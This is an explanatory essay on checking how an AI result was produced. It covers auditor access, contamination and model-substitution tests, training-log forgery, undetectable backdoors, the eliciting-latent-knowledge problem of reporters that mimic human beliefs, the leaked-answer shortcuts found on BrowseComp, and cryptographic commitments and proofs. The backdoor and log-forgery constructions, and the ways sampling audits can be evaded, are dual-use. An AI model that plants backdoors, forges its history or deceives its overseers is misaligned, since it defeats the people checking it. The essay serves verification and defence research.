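# Checking how an AI result was produced when only the result can be seen

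## Rules about process and what a checker can see

A process rule is a rule about how someone produces a result, such as "candidates must work without notes". An examiner who receives only the finished script cannot apply this rule, since a candidate with notes can hand in the same script, so schools put invigilators in the room. By contrast, anyone who has the answer and a way of checking it can apply a rule about the result itself, such as "the answer must be correct". Many proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are process rules. They limit how much computing a developer may use to build a system, or which data the developer may use, or they require an answer to come from one named system. The person checking often has only the finished text or system.

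Researchers call this checking verification. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to check claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. Claims about behaviour are easier to check than claims about development, because a tester can run the system again, but development is over by the time anyone asks about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party that claims to have followed a process and "verifier" for the party that checks the claim.

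A competition problem asks for a probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and contestants submit the sum m + n. The true probability is 9/20, so the right answer is 29. A language model returns 29. It may have reached 9/20 by valid steps, or it may have made a mistake and reached 7/22, whose numerator and denominator also sum to 29. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes this coincidence among its examples of false success. The model may instead have found a leaked answer key on the web, the company selling access may have passed the question to a different model from the one it named, or the developer may have trained the model on this test. A check that takes only the submitted answer as its input has to return the same verdict in every case.

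### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. A training run is the long computation that sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program has the model predict the next word in a large amount of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists training data from public web pages up to May 2025, private data from other firms, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

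Later stages commonly include reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program shifts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be another model or, for a problem like the one above, a few lines of code that compare the submitted number with 29. Many models also write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

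When the run ends, the weights remain. Every document and every reward had some effect on them, but they contain no list of either.

### Four process rules

One process rule concerns how training rewards reasoning. Under outcome supervision, the grader looks only at the final result, so the attempt that reaches 7/22 through a mistake and submits 29 earns full marks. Under process supervision, the grader judges the steps, so the attempt loses marks for the mistake. Ought, a research organisation that argues for supervising process, points out that people already trust much work because of its steps. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, though they had not watched a series of similar telescopes unfold.

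Models can reach many right answers through invalid steps. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models whose training had rewarded final answers. The models answered 117 correctly (80.1 per cent), but the readers found valid reasoning behind only 58 of those. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and none had a valid derivation. The standard was strict, since a single unjustified step made a solution invalid. The study did not compare these models with others trained under process supervision, so it does not show that outcome supervision caused the gap. A developer's promise to reward steps is also hard to verify, because it concerns the grader used in training, which is not released with the model.

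Another rule requires written reasoning to be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports the computation that led to the answer, and it is separate from validity. Suppose training has left the answer 29 in the weights, but the model still writes out a clean derivation of 9/20. Every line would be valid, yet the text would misreport where the answer came from. Monitorability is a less demanding property. It is the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given behaviour, such as copying from a leaked key. Detection is sometimes easy. One solution described in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* solves a wrong equation, obtains x = −827, and on the next line states the correct answer, x = 73. A more smoothly written solution would not have shown this jump.

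Leaked keys do turn up in practice. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the score of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after improved detection software flagged 11 solutions that a team of model instances had reached by unintended routes. The company blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, so it could evidently have solved most of them without the leak. The overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Nobody could have identified the 11 solutions from the score.

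Rules on compute and data require a developer to keep a training run under a FLOP limit, or to train only on the data it has declared. The finished model sometimes contains evidence of what it was trained on. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, the model completed the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems. A model that can do this for a problem was very probably trained on its text, and may have been trained on the answer too. A breach of a FLOP limit is harder to detect from the model, because better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computing.

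The remaining rule concerns which weights produced an answer. Most customers use a large model through an API, which lets their software send a question and receive text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a provider that bills for the advertised model but answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper one, and calls the practice "invisible in any single response". If the cheaper model also answers 29, the customer has a correct answer but has not received the service on the bill. A researcher who publishes the result under the advertised model's name makes a false claim about which model produced it, even though the sum is right.

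### What the verifier holds, and who controls it

A verifier may hold anything from a bare answer to readings from a power meter. Each kind of material passes through somebody's hands first.

| What the verifier holds | Who controls it | What it can settle about the answer 29 |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | The prover, who chooses what to send | Whether 29 is correct |
| A trace that the prover wrote, such as a chain of thought or a training log | The prover, who can edit or invent it | Whether the steps on the page are valid |
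| The weights | The prover, until the handover; afterwards the verifier can run any test on the copy | Whether this model can solve such problems, and whether it can recite this one |
| A signed record | Whoever holds the signing key: the prover, a chip maker or a third party | Whether anyone has altered the record since the signing |
| Physical measurements, such as power use or traffic between chips | Whoever builds, installs and guards the sensors | Roughly how much computing took place, and whether it fits the declared work |

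*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next word. White-box access gives full access to the model, so the auditor can inspect its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the model was developed and is used, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

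Their comparison of access levels matters for process rules because it shows what white-box access leaves out. White-box access allows stronger attacks on a model and closer study of its internals, but evaluating the training data or the training method requires outside-the-box access. An auditor with every weight of the model that answered 29 can give it new problems of the same type, and good results would be fair evidence of ability. The auditor would still have to ask the developer which documents went into training.

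A checker with only black-box access is in an even weaker position. Baker and colleagues note that tests of a public product miss whatever a developer runs in private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester's questions and rig the replies, though recognising them may be difficult. They add that a model's behaviour may not reveal its cause. If a model is easy to misuse, for example, someone may have trained its safeguards away, or the safeguards may never have been good enough.

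In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, based largely on how much an auditor must trust the company. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company, whereas those at the highest level could rule out material deception by it. The researchers place the best current practice at level 1 and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.

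Some cryptographic tools make a prover's records harder to fake. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a prover carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the private inputs. An attestation is a hardware device's signed statement about which program and data it has loaded.

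All of these apply only to what somebody chose to record. A developer can commit to an honest log of one training run and leave out a second, and physical measurements are meant to help detect such undeclared computation. Baker and colleagues split the verifier's task into checking that the declared uses of computing are as described and checking that no large undeclared uses exist. For the second task, they consider power meters, devices that intercept traffic between chips, interviews, and protection for whistleblowers. Security features inside a chip give the closest view of its work, but the verifier must still trust the chip's suppliers, whereas both sides can inspect devices outside the chip. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet built many of these technologies or tested them under attack.

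### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well any of this works varies in kind and in strength. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including tricks that no prover has yet tried, but it does not show whether a real data centre meets those assumptions.

In a controlled experiment, researchers arrange the history themselves, or know it for certain, and then see whether a check recovers it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examined the recitation test this way on seven small open models. The problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, appeared after all seven models, so none could have trained on them. Yet when the models received the first 80 per cent of each problem, they completed the rest exactly in 6.2 per cent of cases. AIME problems tend to end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which is all that remains to guess at that point. With the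 first 40 or 60 per cent there were no exact matches, so the finding does not undermine the 54.6 per cent figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The test may also miss real exposure. Two models built from versions of Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall of their own, and Anand advises treating a clean result as weak evidence. Such control limited the experiment's scale to only 30 problems from 2026 and models far smaller than the leading ones.

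Engineering tests measure whether a tool works, how often it errs and what it costs. The audit in *API-TAIL* sends 200 requests and costs less than 16 US cents. When a provider swapped the model on a tenth of requests, the audit detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the swap. Figures like these apply to the substitutes that the testers chose, and a provider who has read the paper could choose a different one.

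Outside observers study systems already in use, without the prover's help. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model connections from three unofficial resellers by comparing their replies with the characteristic replies of known models, and 11 failed. Laboratory experiments cannot provide this evidence about the real market. But the observers never learn how the replies were actually produced. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with some other model is evidence of substitution but does not prove it, and that passing in one period does not guarantee passing in the next.

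Case reports from companies, journalists or the people involved can establish that a dispute or breach occurred. They don't show how often this happens, and the party with the most at stake often holds the records. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. It came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That settles the result, but not how it was produced. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing closely related work and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster asked whether that private material had played a part in the solution.

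Comparing the proofs did not settle whether the pair's data had helped OpenAI's system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, while Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Independent work can arrive at a similar method, and a system helped by the pair's data could still arrive at a different one. OpenAI at first said that it had accessed no specific user data but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company called it impossible that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system in any way. The later statement is firmer but narrower, since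 it covers only one person's prompts over two months. Buckmaster said, "I do not know whether our data was used", and OpenAI holds the records that could show this.

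## Theory: why one output fits many histories

A checker who receives the answer 29 and suspects a leaked key can put the question in terms of probability. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

odds of a leak after seeing the answer = odds before × (chance of this answer with a leak ÷ chance of this answer with valid reasoning)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If both processes return 29 equally often, the ratio is 1 and the answer does not change the odds. Suppose instead that a leak always produces 29 and valid reasoning produces it 80 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 1.25, and a 1 per cent probability of a leak rises to about 1.25 per cent, so the correct answer counts very slightly against the prover.

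A test helps when it flags forbidden and permitted processes at different rates. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of the models whose developers used forbidden data and 1 per cent of the others, and that 1 per cent of models are in breach. Among 10,000 models, 100 are in breach and the test flags 60 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 compliant ones. The probability that a flagged model is in breach is 60/159, or about 38 per cent. That would justify a closer inspection, but most of the flagged developers would be innocent. A clean result lowers the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability of a breach would rise from 38 to about 97 per cent, provided that the two tests' errors were independent. Running the same test twice would not achieve this, because whatever caused one false alarm would probably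 cause another.

A test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two processes. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the processes' probabilities of producing an output in the set. It is 0 if each output is equally likely under both processes and 1 if they have no outputs in common. The test above can therefore exist only if the distance is at least 0.59.

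A prover may also be able to shrink the distance. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, considers someone who edits images from one source to pass them off as coming from another. The largest gap that any detector can guarantee between its results on genuine and edited images equals the distance between the genuine images and the closest imitation that the permitted edits can produce. If the edits can reduce this distance to zero, every detector fails, and keeping the detector secret only makes the forger's search harder. The proof requires only that the set of possible outputs be finite, so it also applies to text of limited length. Yao also fooled several publicly available detectors with small pixel changes, but those failures may be due to weaknesses in those detectors and do not show where the limit lies.

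### Forging a training history

A model's weights contain far more information than one answer, but they can also fit several training histories, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Machine unlearning means removing a record's influence from a model, for example after a person withdraws consent. The surest method is to retrain without the record. Retraining is expensive, so a developer has a motive to claim to have done it while leaving the model unchanged.

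The construction exploits the way training averages over examples. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and works out, for each one, how changing the weights would affect the error on it (the gradient). It then moves the weights according to the average:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the batch

An average does not identify its ingredients. The numbers 2 and 4 average to 3, and so do 1 and 5.

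A developer can keep a training log that contains checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the batch used between each consecutive pair. A verifier replays a step and accepts it if the result falls within some tolerance, ε, of the next checkpoint. Some tolerance is usually necessary because chips and software round numbers differently. A developer who wants to hide the use of a particular record can forge the log by keeping every checkpoint and replacing each batch that contains the record with one that doesn't but has nearly the same average gradient. If every altered step still replays within ε, the log supports the claim that the developer never used the record, even though the model is unchanged.

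The same weights now have one valid training history that includes the record and another that leaves it out. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no property of the weights, or even of the whole sequence of checkpoints, can define "this record was not used". A claim that the record was not used has to be about the procedure someone ran, and it needs evidence of that procedure.

The proof that suitable batches exist relies on large samples. Suppose the original and replacement examples are drawn at random from the same population, and let σ² be the total variance of the update from a single example. The average update over b examples then differs from the population average by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(bε²). If the averages of two batches are both within ε of the population average, they are within 2ε of each other, so one batch can replace the other. For any ε above zero, the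 probability that both averages are this close approaches 1 as b grows.

This guarantee can require very large batches. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, a batch of 10,000 examples misses with probability at most 1 per cent. But over a log of 1,000 steps, the guaranteed chance of forging every step is below one in 10,000, and raising it to 99.9 per cent takes batches of 100 million. The strongest version of the theorem assumes that the developer can choose any batch size and draw unlimited new examples. The theorem also requires a common population, so it gives no reason to think that a developer could pass off a model trained on medical records as one trained on news articles.

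Forging a single record is easier than the general theorem suggests, because most of each batch can stay the same. Thudi and colleagues tried it on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches that excluded a chosen image and kept the one whose training step came closest to the recorded step. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded ones. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the idea to disputes over training data, where a developer could forge a log to deny a statistical finding that a record had been used.

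Later researchers dispute whether such forgeries would pass a careful check. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable. Every checkpoint sampled in the paper met these conditions, although the earlier method had classed them all as forgeable. The two results are compatible because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step, which Baluta and colleagues do not.

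The dispute therefore depends on how much error a verifier should accept. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forged steps with honest replays on small networks. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times the largest honest discrepancy, which an informed verifier would catch. The margin fell to about 100 times with bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training. When the forger using bfloat16 had to replace only one example in a batch of 100, some forged errors were no larger than honest ones.

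The right tolerance also depends on the hardware. Suliman and colleagues found that honest replays of LeNet differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the original type of graphics chip, but could differ by as much as 10⁻⁶ on another type, which is about the size of the error in the original forging trial. A verifier with the original type of chip could probably reject such a forgery. Without that chip, the verifier might have to accept the forgery or risk rejecting honest developers.

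*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives a geometric reason why close forgeries are hard for a forger to find. The set of data points whose gradients match a given gradient to within ε has a volume that shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. In linear regression r is 2, so with ten-dimensional data a tolerance ten times tighter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. A forger who needs a very close match would have to use unusual data, which a statistical test might expose. This defence weakens at looser tolerances. The forged batches for LeNet-5 consisted of ordinary digits from the training set.

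### Undetectable backdoors

Forging attaches a false history to an unchanged model, but a dishonest trainer can also tamper with the model itself and make it look honestly trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. This hidden mechanism, called a backdoor, is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

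In the black-box version of the theorem, the detector cannot look inside the model. The construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with a public key. The firm builds a signature check into the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and go to the original classifier. When an input signed by the firm passes, the model returns the output the firm chose.

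A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist. Reading the model's code would not help anyone find a triggering input, but it might reveal the signature check.

The white-box version covers a detector that has every weight and all the training data. It applies to particular training methods, chiefly random Fourier features, which uses a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The hidden layer computes cosines of random combinations of the input. An honest trainer draws the hidden weights from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, while the dishonest firm uses a distribution that looks the same but has a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the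 key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision.

To spot the pattern, a detector would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers base post-quantum encryption on the difficulty of such problems. The firm tampers only with the random numbers, so it can run the prescribed program faithfully on the bank's own data. A proof that it did so would not reveal the backdoor unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

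The theorem does not show that any commercial language model contains such a backdoor, or that backdoors in general are undetectable. The white-box proof does not extend to networks in which training adjusts every layer. The backdoor's key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an altered input beside the original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that outsiders without the key can efficiently do better than its holder.

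Their own construction covers deep networks if the first layer is a fixed Gaussian matrix that compresses the input, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The construction also defeats detectors with unlimited computing power, because the honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance. At a distance of 0.01, no test could detect backdoors at a rate more than one percentage point above its false-alarm rate.

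This backdoor lets the trainer change any input with almost no change in the output. With unlimited computing power, a detector could find two different inputs with nearly the same output by brute force. But this would not show whether the trainer planted a backdoor, because honestly trained models of this kind also contain such pairs.

A user can sometimes remove the danger of a backdoor in a model without learning whether the model had one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for some problems whose true answers have a suitable mathematical structure. The method protects the user but doesn't reveal the model's history.

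### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same ambiguity can arise without a dishonest trainer. The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is an AI system that predicts what security cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. A planning program chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good, but some actions might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond appears safe after a theft. The prediction model may contain information that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to train a system to report it.

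An obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the prediction model's internal values and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label the cases they can judge, and training rewards the reporter for matching their answers. Two different kinds of reporter would score perfectly. A direct translator turns the model's internal information into an answer, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that answer. The two agree on every case that people judge correctly, but when the footage hides a theft, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

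Each labelled case therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product over a million cases is still 1. Which reporter emerges depends on which one the training method finds more easily, and this acts as the prior odds. Researchers have proposed extra tasks and penalties to favour the translator. One proposal penalises a reporter that would be useful for predicting people's judgements, as a human simulator should be. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator is so scrambled that it is useless for that task and escapes the penalty. The developer still cannot tell which reporter the training has produced.

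ARC tests proposals through a game in which a "builder" suggests a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would work poorly. A counterexample shows that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Some experimental evidence is encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* found that simple readings of a model's internal values usually recovered the right answer even when its output was wrong.

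ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking why an output occurred. The developer first finds an explanation for the diamond's appearance on camera in cases without tampering, then tests whether the same explanation holds for a new case. A thief who fakes the footage can leave the picture unchanged, but the picture then has a different cause. This test amounts to a process rule for the computation inside the model.

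### How far the results reach

These arguments rule out certainty in the worst case, but there can still be good evidence against a developer who is careless or has broken a rule without trying to hide it. Such a developer has not deliberately made the model behave like a compliant developer's model, so the likelihood ratio can be far from 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's word-for-word recall of MATH-500 problems is an example of such evidence.

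Error rates measured on careless developers may not hold for careful ones. Suppose that developers in breach learn how the 60 per cent test works and reduce its detection rate to 5 per cent. If the false alarm rate and the prior stay the same, the probability that a flagged model is in breach falls to 5/104, or about 5 per cent, and a clean result barely changes the probability of breach. However, evasion can take a lot of computation. In the forging search of Thudi and colleagues, a developer who tries 1,000 candidate batches for each forged step does the work of 1,000 training steps to forge it, and must forge a step for every pass that training made over the record.

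The results also depend on what the checker is allowed to see. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that the bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm used them. This would block the white-box backdoor, but it suits a firm that provides only computing power better than one that also designs the training. Knowing how a program was built also helps with the related problem of deciding whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence works for all programs of manageable size. However, in the example they use to prove this, a defender who had the original key used to build the program could easily recognise the trigger.

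## Theory: what records and proofs can guarantee

The log forgeries described by Thudi and colleagues work only if the developer can rewrite the log after training ends. A developer who wants to be believed can give up that ability by committing to the records in advance and letting the verifier choose which ones to open.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Commitments rely on hashes, which are often 256 bits long. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash, so a prover who publishes a file's hash cannot later pass off a different file as the original. The hash alone may not keep the file secret, though. If the file contains only a whole number from 0 to 999, anyone can hash all thousand possibilities and see which one matches. The prover therefore adds a long random string:

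commitment = hash(record, random string)

To open the commitment, the prover sends the record and the random string, and the verifier recomputes the hash.

A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date. The record may still be false, but an early date makes some kinds of fabrication much harder. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that developers commit to their training data and settings before a run begins. At that point the developer does not know what weights the run will produce, so it cannot prepare a false log that leads to them. It is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data during the run, because those data do not exist at the start.

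A long run produces many records, but the verifier will want to see only a few. With a Merkle tree, the prover can commit to all the records using one value. For eight checkpoints, the prover hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one, called the root. The prover publishes only the root. To open checkpoint 3, the prover sends it along with three hashes: the hash of checkpoint 4, the combined hash of checkpoints 1 and 2, and the combined hash of checkpoints 5 to 8. The verifier hashes checkpoint 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final value matches the published root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the list, so opening one record out of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

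### Replaying a random sample

After the prover publishes the root, the verifier picks some training steps at random. For each one, the prover opens the checkpoints on either side, and the verifier replays the step.

Suppose a fraction f of the steps is false. One random choice lands on a genuine step with probability 1 − f, and k independent choices all do so with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching the prover is therefore:

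1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the steps are false, replaying 300 randomly chosen steps catches the prover about 95 per cent of the time, however long the run is, so sampling suits very large records. Never choosing the same step twice improves the odds slightly. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, uses the same mathematics to check whether a storage company still holds a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1 per cent of the file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 blocks detects the corruption with more than 99 per cent probability, and about 460 would also be enough for a far larger file.

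The formula is much less kind when the false steps are rare. For a run of 100,000 steps, with no step chosen twice:

| False steps | Chance that 300 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.99 per cent | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95 per cent | About 300 |
| 100 | 26 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.3 per cent | 95,000 |

Sampling would almost certainly catch a developer who did a tenth of the training on undeclared data. But it does very little to protect a rule that a single step can break, such as "this test must never appear in training", because the verifier would have to repeat nearly the whole run to check it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scheme for verifying training by replay, gives the example of a backdoor planted in one segment. In its small experiments, the chance of drawing any particular segment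 was between 1.5 and 12 per cent.

The formula also assumes that every false step fails when the verifier replays it. If a false step fails only with probability q, the chance of detection drops to 1 − (1 − fq)^k. With 1 per cent of steps false, 300 replays and q at 10 per cent, that chance is 26 per cent. If a forged step falls within the verifier's tolerance, q is zero and more replays do not help. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, found this with chains of AI tasks whose outputs vary from run to run. A fixed threshold caught 2 of 29 fabrications that were close to the genuine output. Using the same five re-executions, a threshold set separately for each execution caught 19 of the 29 without rejecting any honest result.

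The prover must also be unable to predict which segments will be checked. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of segments is drawn gradually as training proceeds, the developer can fabricate the rest of the run without risk after the last draw. Checking each segment independently with the same small probability would avoid this. Finally, the prover has to keep the evidence available, as *OVIG* (2026) assumes in its own replay scheme. A record that the prover cannot open should count as a failed check, because otherwise a dishonest prover could avoid detection by claiming to have lost a checkpoint.

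### How a succinct proof works

Ateniese and colleagues handle rare errors in stored files by having the customer add redundant blocks using an error-correcting code, so that any damage small enough to escape the sample can be repaired. A verifier cannot repair a false training step this way, but a related encoding can spread the step's effect so widely that checking a small sample reveals it. This is the main idea behind many succinct proofs.

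*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) defines the two basic properties of a proof system. Completeness means that a prover with a true claim can convince the verifier. Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a small, known probability, whatever the prover does. Sampling 300 steps of a 100,000-step run is a poor proof system, because a run with one false step passes 99.7 per cent of the time.

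A succinct proof begins by turning the computation into equations. Suppose part of a neural network multiplies an input of 4 by a weight of 3 and adds 5. The prover records the intermediate value p and the result y, which must satisfy p = 3 × 4 and y = p + 5. A program with 100,000 multiplications gives 100,000 equations of the form a × b = c, with the additions absorbed into the values of a and b. Further equations set the output of one operation equal to the input of the next. If all the equations hold, the computation is correct. But checking them one at a time would save no work, and checking only a sample would probably miss a single false one.

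The prover therefore encodes the values as polynomials, which are formulas such as x² + 5x + 2. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power of x, and two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. For example, x² + 5x + 2 and x² + 4x + 2 differ in one number and agree only at x = 0. The prover finds a polynomial A(x) that equals the first a at x = 1, the second a at x = 2 and so on, and does the same for b and c. The multiplications are all correct exactly when A(x)B(x) − C(x) is zero at every whole number from 1 to 100,000. Algebra gives another way to put this. There must be a polynomial Q(x) such that

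A(x)B(x) − C(x) = Z(x)Q(x), where Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − 100,000)

If any multiplication is wrong, no such Q exists, so whatever Q the prover tries, the two sides are different polynomials. Both have degree less than 200,000, so they agree at fewer than 200,000 points.

The prover now calculates A, B, C and Q at 800,000 other points, puts the values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier picks 20 of these points at random, and the prover opens them. A false claim satisfies the equation at fewer than a quarter of the points, so its probability of passing all 20 checks is below (1/4)^20, or less than one in a trillion. In the sampling formula, the encoding has raised f from 1 in 100,000 to more than three-quarters.

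This sketch leaves out some details. A separate test has to confirm that the committed values come from polynomials of low degree. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps the values from growing. Designers replace 1, 2, 3 and so on with points for which Z has a short formula, since the verifier would otherwise need 100,000 multiplications to calculate Z.

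ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) explains that the Merkle tree keeps the proof short because the prover sends only the opened values and their hashes. Opening each point takes about 20 hashes, and a computation ten times as long adds only three or four more. The verifier may have to process the program once beforehand, but can then check many runs of it with little computation. Nitulescu's *zk-SNARKs* introduces the proofs of that name, whose length does not depend on the size of the private input.

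The opened values could still reveal something about the data or the weights. To prevent this, the prover can add a random multiple of Z to each of A, B and C. Z is zero at the points that record the computation, so this leaves the values there unchanged and randomizes the values elsewhere. With enough randomness for the number of points opened, the proof is zero-knowledge. Not every succinct proof includes this step. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, complain that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely succinct.

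A live exchange of questions and answers convinces only the person who chose the questions, because an outsider cannot rule out that the two sides arranged them beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets anyone check the proof later by deriving the questions from a hash of the prover's commitment. But the prover can keep changing the random string in the commitment until the questions miss the error. Against a replay audit that catches cheating 95 per cent of the time, this would take about 20 attempts, so such an audit needs random choices from an outside source. A succinct proof can make the search hopeless. In the example above, opening 64 points would bring the chance of success per attempt below one in 10³⁸.

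Producing the proof takes much more computation than running the program. The prover has to keep every intermediate value, calculate the polynomials at many additional points and hash the results. In the example, 100,000 multiplications lead to 3.2 million encoded values. Some operations that are simple for a chip also require many equations. To prove that a 32-bit number is positive, for instance, a prover may have to split it into bits and show that each one is either 0 or 1. Training mostly uses rounded decimals, which the prover must represent as whole numbers, and the rounding requires equations too. Thaler writes that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken trillions of years to prove even short computations. By 2023 general-purpose systems had become practical for some uses, but proving still took a lot of computation.

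The completed proof shows that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. For the competition problem in the first section, it could show that a model with certain committed weights received the question and returned 29. Proving whether the developer had trained those weights on a leaked answer key would take a proof about the training run.

### Attestation and signatures

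Attestation avoids most of this overhead, because the machine runs the program once in the ordinary way and a chip signs a statement about it. The verifier has to trust the chip instead of checking the computation.

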